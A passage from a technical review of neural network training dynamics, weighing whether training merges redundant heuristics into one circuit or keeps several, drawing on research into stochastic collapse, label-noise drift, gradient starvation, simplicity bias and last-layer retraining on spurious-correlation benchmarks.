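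One commenter illustrated the barrier argument with metals. Many metals never become a single large crystal, even over geological time and even when doing so would lower their energy, because atoms must first break away from the grains they are in. The commenter, who knew hardware design, also could not see how small changes would turn an ordinary multiplier circuit into one that uses Karatsuba's method, a faster way to multiply large numbers, without passing through designs that work worse than either.

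In defence of Pope's view came the reply that a large network could contain both algorithms and form a weighted sum of their outputs,

$$a\,A(x,y) + (1-a)\,B(x,y),$$

with $a$ falling smoothly from 1 to 0. The output is right throughout, so there is no barrier. The objector answered that this is pruning, not a change from one algorithm into another, because B has to exist already. The reply had itself conceded that a network was unlikely to develop two multiplication algorithms at once.

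The objection holds for algorithms that the network has yet to build. It matters much less for redundant heuristics, since both already exist and pruning one would count as consolidation. But the route leaves the outputs unchanged, so something other than the average gradient has to push the network along it.

### How noise makes neurons vanish or coincide

Networks normally train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this noise can draw a network towards a simpler one.

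Their theory starts from *invariant sets*, regions of weight space that SGD can never leave once it enters. For example, if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and its activation function maps zero to zero, SGD keeps those weights at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

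Noise attracts the weights to such a set because it fades as they approach. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, so after ten of each it has typically shrunk to about 6% of its original size. In one dimension, with the invariant set at $\theta = 0$, Chen and colleagues prove that the set is attractive when

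$$\mathcal{L}''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} D''(0) > 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at the set, and $D''(0)$ measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from the set. The noise term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the noise term is large enough, the condition holds even where $\mathcal{L}''(0)$ is negative, so noise can keep a neuron at zero even though the loss would be lower if the neuron grew.

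For a single neuron with input $x$ and squared-error loss, and random noise added to the labels, the paper proves that zero is attractive if

$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the activation function at zero, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\zeta$ the size of the label noise. The right-hand side is the strength of the signal that the neuron could pick up. Now suppose that other neurons already fit the labels. The $y_i$ that matter to this neuron are then only the errors left over, which are close to zero, so a little noise is enough to keep the neuron at zero. Low loss would thus make a duplicate *easier* to remove. But the result is local. It applies to a neuron whose weights are already small, and a well-established duplicate may never get that close.

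The evidence for identical neurons is mostly empirical. Chen and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. A higher learning rate generally left fewer distinct neurons. In another experiment, training loss and test accuracy levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of distinct neurons kept falling as long as the learning rate stayed high. Networks kept at the high rate for longer also did better on test images after the rate dropped.

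This is good evidence that networks can simplify without visible progress in the loss, but weaker evidence about what happens at very low loss, because the loss can level off before it gets close to zero. Batch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. Each gradient has that example's residual error as a factor, so the noise vanishes when all the errors do. Chen and colleagues list any point of exactly zero loss as an invariant set, since SGD stops there.

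### Label noise after the data have been fitted

Noise in the labels keeps the updates going. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied networks trained on squared error with a fresh random disturbance added to each label at each step. They proved that a solution with zero training error on the true labels attracts the weights only if it is a local minimum, among all such solutions, of

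$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left\|\nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\right\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the network's output. This quantity measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. The theorem holds for any depth and width, provided the network's first three derivatives are bounded. In the paper's experiments, SGD without label noise stopped near the first solution that fitted the data, and different starting weights gave different solutions.

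*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains why the weights drift even though the noise averages to zero. The noise repeatedly pushes the weights off the surface of zero-loss solutions, and the gradient brings them back. Because the surface curves, these two movements don't quite cancel, which leaves a small, steady movement along the surface. The loss is flat in that direction, so nothing reverses the drift. Its speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes the process take about four times as many steps.

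Suppose the formula is applied to the two-layer model of the tinted digits, with squared error and a target output of 1, and that colour has strength 1 and shape strength 0.5. If colour contributes $c_1$ and shape $c_2$, with $c_1 + c_2 = 1$ and each path's two weights in balance, the sensitivity is $2c_1 + c_2$, which is 2 for a network that uses only colour and 1 for a network that uses only shape. Label noise therefore moves the network from colour to shape after it has fitted the data, provided shape contributes at least a little to begin with. The drift favours the weaker feature because random changes to a weight affect the output more when the weight acts on a stronger feature. Weight decay would push the other way, because the weaker feature needs larger weights.

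This drift replaces one working heuristic with another at zero training error, which should hardly ever happen if claim (b) is right. But the outcome depends on sensitivity to the weights, not on generality in Pope's sense, since both heuristics are right on every training image. If the two features are equally strong, the sensitivity is the same for every split between them, so the drift does not merge them.

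Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* that label noise eventually makes every neuron in a two-layer nonlinear network give the same response to each training example. Each of the $m$ neurons then supplies $1/m$ of the answer. In one sense this is complete consolidation, since only one rule remains, but the network has $m$ copies of it, so ablating any one would change little.

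The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The loss is squared error, the learning rate is small, and the second-layer weights are fixed.
- The activation function has a strictly positive slope and third derivative, or is the cube $x^3$. This excludes ReLU.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions.

Large datasets easily violate the last condition. In an experiment with more examples than dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the neurons formed a few clusters instead of one, which looks more like a small set of surviving heuristics.

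Ordinary training seldom adds noise to the labels, but Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data may produce the same drift. They point out that label noise is equivalent to giving every input two slightly different labels, and no network can fit both. Text has this property to some extent, because the same words can have different continuations.

### When neurons can merge

More recently, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) proved in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* that one training step of SGD, Adam or a similar method changes the distance between two neurons' weights by a factor between $1-\eta K$ and $1+\eta K$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For gradient descent, $K$ is the largest curvature of the loss. Two different neurons can become identical only if the learning rate is at least $1/K$, and once identical they never separate. Yang and colleagues connect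 this to a tendency for the curvature to rise in ordinary training until the steps are barely stable, which would take many networks past the threshold.

Below the threshold, the theorem rules out only exact merging. At $\eta K = 0.5$, the distance between the two neurons can still halve at every step, which could bring them a million times closer after 20 steps. They would then be the same neuron in practice, so small learning rates do not protect duplicates from merging as much as the theorem might suggest.

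*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) argues that regularization also leaves a layer with a finite number of distinct neurons, however wide the layer is. In the paper's experiment with weight decay or stochastic training, the dimension of the network's internal representation stopped growing once the network was wide enough.

In the most recent version of the merging view, *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) argue that groups of neurons merge in sudden steps because deep networks have symmetries nested inside one another. Each merger should produce a peak in the variance between training runs, since some runs have merged by then and others have not. They observed series of such peaks in several small networks, including a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and found that weight decay also drove mergers under the optimizer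 AdamW. This resembles Pope's picture of sudden unification, with variance peaks in place of loss spikes. However, the theory assumes that the expected number of separate groups never rises during the period studied, so it describes how merging proceeds but cannot establish that merging will dominate.

The noise results concern neurons, or groups of neurons with the same structure, whose weights come close together. Two neurons that both respond to colour are good candidates for merging. A colour neuron and a shape neuron have very different incoming weights, which would have to change a lot before any attraction between them began, even though the two neurons' outputs on the training images are the same. The results are therefore better evidence that training removes duplicate parts than that it combines different heuristics.

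### Shared gradients

The idea that training favours changes that help with many examples is older than Pope's post. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, observed that the total gradient is strongest where the gradients of individual examples point the same way, and proposed this as a reason networks generalize. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this holds only very early in training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a few difficult ones strongly influence the gradient. A general circuit that helps with a thousand well-fitted examples may then get less signal than a narrow one that helps with a single hard example.

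*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study, attributes an early slowdown in language models' loss improvement to "zero-sum learning", in which the gradients of individual examples increasingly oppose one another, so progress on some examples makes the model worse on others. The total gradient can therefore be weak even when the individual errors are still large, and a slow change in the loss doesn't by itself show that the network has few errors left to learn from.

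In their 2026 workshop paper *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that language models generalize because examples with shared gradients lead to shared solutions. They tested the idea and report that it helps explain how circuits form. This supports Pope's claim that training favours circuits useful to many examples. It bears less directly on claim (b), since a shared gradient can help build a general circuit without removing the earlier narrow ones.

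## The case that several heuristics persist because together they lower the loss

A simpler explanation, the low-hanging fruit view, is that gradient descent built each narrow circuit because it helped, and each survives because removing it would still raise the loss. On this view, a network with several heuristics has not run out of gradient or stopped training too early.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposed in 2023 that several heuristics persist because together they lower the loss, as an alternative to the idea that training favours the simplest program that fits the data. The usual argument for simplicity is that simple solutions leave many weights free to vary, so they fill larger regions of weight space and are easier for training to find. According to the write-up, however, SGD only follows the gradient on the current batch, which contains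 no information about a simpler solution far away. Training makes whatever improvement is nearest, and the resulting circuit usually stays in place. A network that runs short of weights may overwrite old circuits, but in the write-up's small models the large circuits mostly lasted until the end of training.

### Two short searches or one long one

Suppose a circuit works only if ten binary settings are all correct. A random guess succeeds about once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ guesses. If a second circuit of the same size also lowers the loss by itself, the search can keep the first and start on the second, so finding both takes about 2,000 guesses. A single circuit with 20 settings that does nothing until all of them are correct takes about a million guesses.

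A single circuit with the same loss is harder to find than the pair, even if it is more compact. A circuit with 15 settings would take about 33,000 guesses to find, 16 times as many as the two small circuits, even though they need 20 correct settings between them. So a search of this kind will usually find two heuristics long before it finds one more compact algorithm that does equally well.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient descent learns a sparse parity gradually rather than by guessing. In a sparse parity, the label depends on whether an even or odd number of $k$ particular bits are switched on, out of $n$ bits in total. The gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning, and training amplifies this advantage over time, although the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops suddenly. If that drop came from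 a lucky guess, a few runs would succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on the random choice of batches.

The guessing picture is therefore wrong about the mechanism, but it may still rank tasks correctly by difficulty, since training time in these experiments grew roughly as a power of $n$ that increased with $k$. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give a more rigorous version of the argument. Their targets are sums of products of input bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$. The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new bits the network must learn at once if it learns the products in the best order. They conjecture that the leap determines the training time, whatever the total number of bits. They prove this for a class of functions with Gaussian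 inputs, using two-layer networks and a somewhat modified SGD.

For example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning the product of four particular bits out of 100 takes about $100^3$, or a million, steps. If the target also includes the product of the first two of those bits, learning it takes about 100 steps. Likewise, two separate products of ten bits each have a leap of 10, while one product of 15 bits has a leap of 15, so the pair is easier to learn even though it involves more bits. This matches the guessing argument quite well. However, the products in these targets are uncorrelated, so fitting one leaves the error from the others unchanged. The theory explains why a network learns several complementary parts in turn, but not why it would learn a second rule for examples it already gets right.

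### Images with a digit and a pattern

The low-hanging fruit write-up predicts that a network will learn two rules even when either could do the whole task, as long as they are about equally easy to learn. A companion post, *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, describes the experiment that tested this. It used two sets of labelled images:

- handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection;
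- random 6×6 black-and-white patterns, each assigned a label from 0 to 9 at random and enlarged to the size of a digit image.

Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label. A network could classify the image by reading the digit or by memorizing the patterns, and the experimenters designed the two tasks to be similarly complex.

A convolutional network reached about 95% accuracy on the mixed images. It also scored above 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10%. The network had never seen either kind of image by itself, so it must have learned something about both digits and patterns from the mixed images.

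The next step was to remove one rule and keep the other. The method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose top eigenvectors are the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. To damage the pattern rule, the experimenters took a top eigenvector $v$ for the pattern images and removed the part of it that mattered most for digits:

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^T V)\,v.$$

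Here the rows of $V$ are the top eigenvectors for the digit images, and $t$ sets how far the weights move. The loss on pure digits hardly changed, while the loss on pure patterns rose steeply. The reverse procedure hurt performance on digits but not on patterns. This suggests that the two rules depended on largely separate directions in weight space.

The network in this steering test had extra pretraining on the pure images, which gave it high accuracy on both kinds. The test shows that two rules can coexist as separate modules, but the evidence that they form without that pretraining is weaker, since it rests on accuracy of just over 50% on each pure set. However, the companion post reports that a network trained only on mixed images behaved similarly in some quick checks.

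Removing the pattern rule unexpectedly raised the loss on the mixed images. The two experimenters had expected to find a direction that removed the rule without this increase, because every mixed image still contained a readable digit. The increase was considerable, although the mixed loss stayed about ten times lower than the loss on pure patterns.

Let $x$ be the part of the digit rule that is still missing, and $y$ the missing part of the pattern rule. If one complete rule were as good as two, the loss might look like $x^2y^2$, which is zero whenever either rule is complete. Its slope in the $y$ direction is $2x^2y$, so once $x$ reaches zero, the network has no gradient for learning the rest of the pattern rule. This is an extreme case of gradient starvation. The experiment fits a loss more like $x^2y^2 + 0.01(x^2+y^2)$. Here a network with a complete digit rule still has a small loss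 of $0.01y^2$, so gradient descent keeps moving it towards the point where both rules are complete.

But the loss could have risen for two reasons. The pattern rule may have correctly classified images that the digit rule could not. Removing it also takes away its contribution to the logit, which lowers the network's confidence even on images that both rules classified correctly. Strengthening the digit rule would restore the lost confidence but would not help with images that only the pattern rule could classify. A fairer test would strengthen the digit rule until confidence recovers and then compare the losses.

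### What a second rule adds

The low-hanging fruit write-up attributes the slope to the first cause. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and rule A gives the right one with near certainty on 90% of inputs and spreads its probability evenly across all ten on the rest. Guessing at random on those inputs brings its accuracy to 91%. The first group adds almost nothing to the loss, and each remaining input adds $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so the average loss is $0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.23$. Rule B is equally good, and its hard cases are independent of A's. If the network adds the two rules' logits, only the 1% of inputs that are hard for both rules still add much to the loss, which falls to 0.023.

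Rules A and B both determine the answer for the same 81% of inputs, so they are redundant heuristics by the definition used here. Each rule also determines the answer for a further 9% of inputs where the other rule cannot, and the network would lose those answers if it dropped that rule. Making A more confident cannot replace B, because A gives all ten answers the same score where it cannot determine the answer, and scaling up equal scores leaves them equal.

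The size of the gain depends on how independent the hard cases are. If half of A's hard cases were also hard for B, the loss would fall only to 0.115, and if A and B had the same hard cases, it would not fall at all. Independence is plausible for the mixed images, where only the label linked a digit to its pattern, but less so for ordinary photographs. Dog-breed classifiers, the companion post's example, have separate detectors for snouts and ears, but a dark or blurred picture may well hide both features.

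*Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* develops the same idea for circuits with graded confidence. If an event starts at even odds and two forecasters with independent information each give odds of 2 to 1 in its favour, the best combined forecast is 4 to 1. The odds multiply, so their logarithms add, and with two possible answers, the logit is the log odds. A network that sums the logits of parallel circuits therefore combines them correctly if their information is independent. The post estimates that two circuits, each with odds of 100 to 1, bring the loss to about 1 in 10,000, and a third brings it to about 1 in a million.

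Those estimates hold only on inputs where all the circuits support the right answer. If two circuits are each wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, they disagree on about 2% of inputs, and the network's output then favours neither answer. The average loss falls from 0.056 with one circuit to 0.015 with two, which is a good improvement but much less than a hundredfold.

### Many frequencies at the largest margin

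The best theoretical support for coexistence comes from modular addition, the task of computing $a+b$ and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime $p$. Networks can solve it with waves. A circuit with frequency $k$ gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. There are $(p-1)/2$ distinct frequencies, and any one of them ranks the right answer first for every pair of numbers. As far as accuracy goes, they are all redundant.

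The margins differ greatly, though. With $p = 59$, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and its closest rival 0.994. The closest rival is a different number for each frequency, so when a network averages all 29 frequencies, each wrong answer's low scores cancel its high ones. The right answer still scores 1, every wrong answer scores −0.017, and the margin is about 180 times larger.

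Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that networks of a certain type have at least one neuron for every frequency, and only one frequency per neuron, when their smallest margin on any training example is as large as possible for a given total size of the weights. This is relevant to training because of an earlier theorem: as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the margin of the solution with the lowest penalized loss approaches this maximum.

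The result requires one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons that square their inputs, and training data that include every pair of numbers. It also depends on an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Spreading a fixed total contribution over many neurons does not increase this sum. Under an ordinary L2 penalty, spreading it over $n$ equal neurons multiplies the penalty by $n^{1/3}$, so the best network may well use fewer frequencies. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with the cubic penalty, the networks used every frequency and reached a margin close to the predicted maximum.

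Networks trained in a more standard way keep only a few frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that three to five frequencies survived in networks trained with strong weight decay, and that the survivors were usually strong at the start. With only one of these frequencies, a network could not do the task. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three, it was close to zero. Something similar may happen in language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that they recall facts by adding together the contributions of several mechanisms, none of which is sufficient alone.

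The theorem counts strongly against the idea that coexisting circuits are always leftovers. In this task, merging all the frequencies into one would make the network worse, so further optimization should not produce that merger. But the theorem describes the best solution, not how a network reaches it, and the number of frequencies a real network learns during training still depends on the gradient each one receives.

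### When starvation and coexistence are compatible

One heuristic can starve another only through the examples that it already fits. Suppose that one in ten of the digit images had no tint. Colour cannot help classify those images, so their residual errors stay near 0.5 and they provide a full-strength gradient until the network learns shape. Because only a tenth of the data provides this gradient, the network learns shape perhaps ten times more slowly, but it does learn it, and shape then also works on the tinted images. The two heuristics are now redundant on 90% of the data, although the network learned shape mainly from the other 10%.

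Heuristics can also coexist without such examples if they grow at similar speeds. In the two-layer growth model, a shape reading half as strong as colour contributed only 0.07 to the final logit of 5. If shape is instead 90% as strong, it contributes 1.53 and colour 3.47, and shape alone gives the right answer a confidence of 0.82. The bound that Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived for rarer features is also looser when the features are closer in frequency. It allows a confidence of up to 99% in a feature half as frequent as the common one, compared with 72% for one a tenth as frequent.

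*Gradient Starvation* reaches a similar conclusion for linearized networks, where large differences in strength between features that share examples cause the harm. So the starvation view and the low-hanging fruit view mostly apply to different data. Starvation should dominate when one rule is much easier to learn than the rest and almost never fails. The network should learn several rules when every available rule leaves some errors, or when several are about equally easy.

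A network learns each additional heuristic more slowly. In the ten-answer example, the first rule cuts the loss by 2.07, the second by 0.21 and an equally good third by 0.02, because each has only a tenth as many unsettled inputs to learn from as the one before. *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* describes how this process can end. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it may scale up its logits until the updates are too small for it to learn further circuits, unless regularization keeps the logits small. This is the effect described in claim (a), but it begins after the network has learned several heuristics instead of after the first.

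Claim (b) is less well supported. If each heuristic handles inputs that the others miss, dropping one would raise the loss, so small residual errors are not needed to explain why the network keeps them all. A single circuit that covered all the same inputs could still replace them without raising the loss. To explain why training does not find one, the low-hanging fruit view relies on the argument that such a circuit is much harder to find than the next small improvement. The experiment with digits and patterns did not test that argument.

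### Exact duplicates

None of this explains why a network would keep two copies of the same heuristic. A duplicate handles no inputs that the original doesn't and cancels none of its errors, just as a second forecaster who always agrees with the first adds no information.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the loss does not determine the number of copies. They trained networks on modular addition and changed only how the learning signal was shared among the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. With ordinary training, about 154 neurons were effectively in use, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When every neuron received a signal of the same size, the number rose to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same wave-based algorithm, and their training losses differed by at most a few percent. Neurons with the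 same frequency can differ in phase, so they are not necessarily exact copies, but a lower training loss does not explain the extra hundred or so.

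## Does learning one cue stop a network from learning another?

When the training data contain two usable cues, the starvation view predicts that a network will barely learn the harder one. The low-hanging fruit view predicts that it will learn both if each still lowers the loss, as happened with the averaged digits and patterns. Researchers ran most of the direct tests between 2018 and 2022, on image classifiers that are small by current standards. In many of these tests, the harder cue had no effect on the network's answers. But researchers who examined such networks often found that the harder cue was represented inside them and was outweighed by the easier one.

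### Networks that ignore the harder cue

To test their theory on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a standard set of pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures classified altered test pictures with 100% accuracy but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, a little worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers and body shapes, but the researchers concluded that the brightness cue had starved these features of gradient and that the network never learned them.

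The measurement doesn't establish that conclusion. Brightness still varies in untouched pictures, but it is now only weakly related to the label. A network that puts enough weight on brightness will misclassify about half of these pictures whether or not it also detects whiskers.

The half-moon test in *Gradient Starvation* has a similar limit. Once a gap between the classes let the network rely on the horizontal coordinate, none of the standard remedies bent the boundary much. These included dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), batch normalization (which rescales activations within each batch) and the Adam optimizer. How far the boundary bends depends on how strong the vertical cue is relative to the horizontal one, so a straight boundary shows that the vertical cue was relatively weak, but not that it was absent.

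*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more revealing test called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image stacks two pictures, either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. The digit always identifies the label, and the photograph nearly always does, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

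To find out which half a network relied on, they replaced one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which broke that half's connection with the label. Randomizing the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Randomizing the photographs left its answers unchanged and its logits essentially the same. If the photographs had contributed to the logits but been outweighed by the digits, the logits would have changed. All four standard architectures they tried behaved this way.

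They got the same result with artificial data, where they could control the difficulty of each cue. In the easy coordinate, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. In the hard coordinates, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs several cuts to separate them. Given one easy coordinate and 249 hard ones, a network with 2,000 hidden neurons used only the easy one. When they removed the easy coordinate, networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, which shows that the easy cue had kept them from learning the bands.

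Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a cue with three bands. After training, the weights on the easy coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the banded coordinate, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the banded coordinate's weights have hardly moved from their starting values. The proof uses hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, so an example stops producing a gradient once its margin reaches 1.

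### When the easier cue makes mistakes

If starvation works only through examples that the easy cue already fits, a network should keep learning other cues when the easy cue fails on a few examples. Shah and colleagues tested this by scrambling the easy coordinate in 10% of the examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-band coordinates still predicted all of them. Even so, the networks relied on the easy coordinate alone and scored about 94% to 95% on test data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

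Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. So the networks had fitted most of the examples for which the easy cue was not enough, but in a way that did not help on new data. They had probably memorized these examples, which is not hard with 50 inputs per example. Memorizing an example removes its residual error as thoroughly as learning a good cue does. This weakens the earlier estimate that a network would learn shape if a tenth of the digit images had no tint, because it would have to learn shape from those images before it had memorized them.

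*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found a similar preference in networks trained on 32-bit strings. One half of each string held an easy cue that a single layer could detect. The other half held a hard cue that depended on a combination of bits, none of which was informative alone. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time.

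They also trained a *decoder*, a simple classifier, to recover each cue from the activations of a network whose weights were held fixed. The decoder recovered the hard cue reliably only from networks whose answers depended on it, and more flexible decoders did hardly any better. This means that the networks that didn't use the hard cue held little or no information about it in their activations.

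Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments gave a more mixed result. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and made two of these properties each predict the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A decoder applied to an untrained network also recovered colour most accurately and texture least accurately, so the preference partly reflects what the random starting weights already pass on. After training, the less favoured property was usually still decodable to some extent, but in one architecture some layers held less information about shape than they had before training.

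Gradient starvation doesn't predict this loss of shape information, because a feature that gets no gradient should stay at its starting level. Something else must have changed the weights that carried shape. Weight decay, which these runs used, may have changed them, or the network may have reused the same neurons for colour. Either would make the competition between cues more severe than low training error alone would.

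### Unlearned or outweighed

A classifier's last layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of the activations before it, $z = \sum_j v_j h_j(x)$. A cue can fail to affect the answer for two reasons. It is *unlearned* if training has not made the activations $h_j$ any more informative about it, and *outweighed* if the activations carry it but the output weights $v_j$ give another cue more influence. Claim (a) is about unlearned cues. It does not cover outweighed cues, because the network has learned them, although they can mislead the network's users just as badly.

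*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that a network often learns a cue it seems to neglect but gives more weight to another. Kirichenko et al. trained a network on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which every training image showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The network scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained on birds against grey scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%.

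They also compared the logits for whole Waterbirds pictures with those for the bird alone and the background alone. The whole picture's logit was close to the sum of the other two. The networks seem to have computed the two cues almost separately and added them at the end, so the bird contributed to every answer, but the background could outweigh it.

If the problem is in the output weights, replacing them should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the output layer, training the new one on a small set of images in which the two cues were uncorrelated. On the usual version of Waterbirds, where 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, so a network can use gender to guess hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On tinted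 digits in five classes, whose colour matched their class perfectly during training, it rose from 0% to 77.3%.

Some of this success comes from the Waterbirds and CelebA networks' pretraining on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs that includes many birds. A new output layer on the ImageNet network, which had no Waterbirds training, reaches 88.7% on the worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, the worst group scored 6.9%, and a new output layer raised this only to 53.9%. So the main Waterbirds result mostly shows that a network can keep its existing bird detectors while it learns to rely on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result without pretraining to the small dataset, which has about 4,800 training images. On CelebA, which is much larger, a new output layer raised the worst-group score of a network trained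 from random weights from 39.8% to 85.0%, which is better evidence that a network can learn a cue and then underuse it.

### What a decoder can and cannot detect

Retraining the output layer is a kind of decoding, and it can succeed even after severe starvation. In the earlier two-layer example, colour contributed 4.93 to the final logit and shape only 0.07. The hidden unit for colour has an activation of 2.22, while the one for shape has an activation of 0.19 and an output weight of 0.37. Retraining the output layer on images in which colour doesn't help could raise shape's output weight to about 27, enough for shape alone to produce a logit of 5.

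The decoder could do almost the same before the network is trained. The shape unit starts with an activation of 0.02, and an output weight of about 220 would turn that into a logit of 5. Noise and regularization would make such large weights less useful, but successful decoding by itself still shows only that the information got through the network. We can conclude that the network learned the cue only if the decoder does better on it than on a network that had no reason to learn the cue.

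Kirichenko and colleagues made this comparison for three sets of stacked images. The upper half was always a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. As a baseline, they trained a network on the upper halves alone and then fitted a new output layer to classify the lower halves. It reached an accuracy of 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles.

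Networks trained on both halves, with the upper half always matching the label, did clearly better than the comparison network only on digits, where the decoder reached about 99%. On clothing and vehicles, they did about the same. The high figure for clothing therefore doesn't show that the networks learned anything about clothing from those labels. The low figure for vehicles, the MNIST-CIFAR case, fits what Shah and colleagues found from the outputs, and the networks seem to have learned little about the photographs. The five-class experiment with tinted digits had no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 77.3% came from training.

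When the upper half contradicted the label in just 1% of the training images, the decoder now beat the comparison network on all three sets and came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the lower halves alone. Such exceptions have large residual errors because the network assigns high probability to the wrong label until it learns something else. Yet in Shah and colleagues' banded data, the easy cue didn't determine the label for 10% of the examples, and the networks still didn't learn the bands. The number of exceptions therefore can't fully explain the difference, and it probably matters less than whether a network can learn the second cue from the exceptions before it memorizes them.

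### What spectral decoupling changed

*Gradient Starvation* tested spectral decoupling, its penalty on large logits, on several image tasks:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, normal images | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, perturbed images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST, colours mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
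| CelebA, all images | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |

Not all of these large improvements bear on whether the network learned a new cue. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with no planted cue. The perturbations were tiny pixel changes chosen to make the network fail. A network that relies on more features should be harder to fool this way, so the result fits the theory. However, the attack uses the network's gradients to choose those changes, and a penalty on the logits alters the gradients, so some of the gain could come from a less effective attack.

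Colored MNIST, the noisier version of the tinted digits, is more informative. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images, so a network that used only colour would score about 10% on the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, which suggests that shape already had some influence. Spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on grey images.

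The decoupled network still used colour despite the penalty. When the test images were blank except for their colour, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, so colour was misleading both. The ordinary network was practically certain of its answers, which requires a logit of at least 7 or so, while the decoupled network's confidence was roughly 0.9, a logit of about 2. If the contributions of colour and shape add together, shape needs to contribute only a little more than 2 in the opposite direction to change the decoupled network's answer. With coloured digits, the decoupled network scored 67.2% in this comparison and the ordinary one 23.9%, so the decoupled network had learned shape well enough to outweigh colour when the two disagreed.

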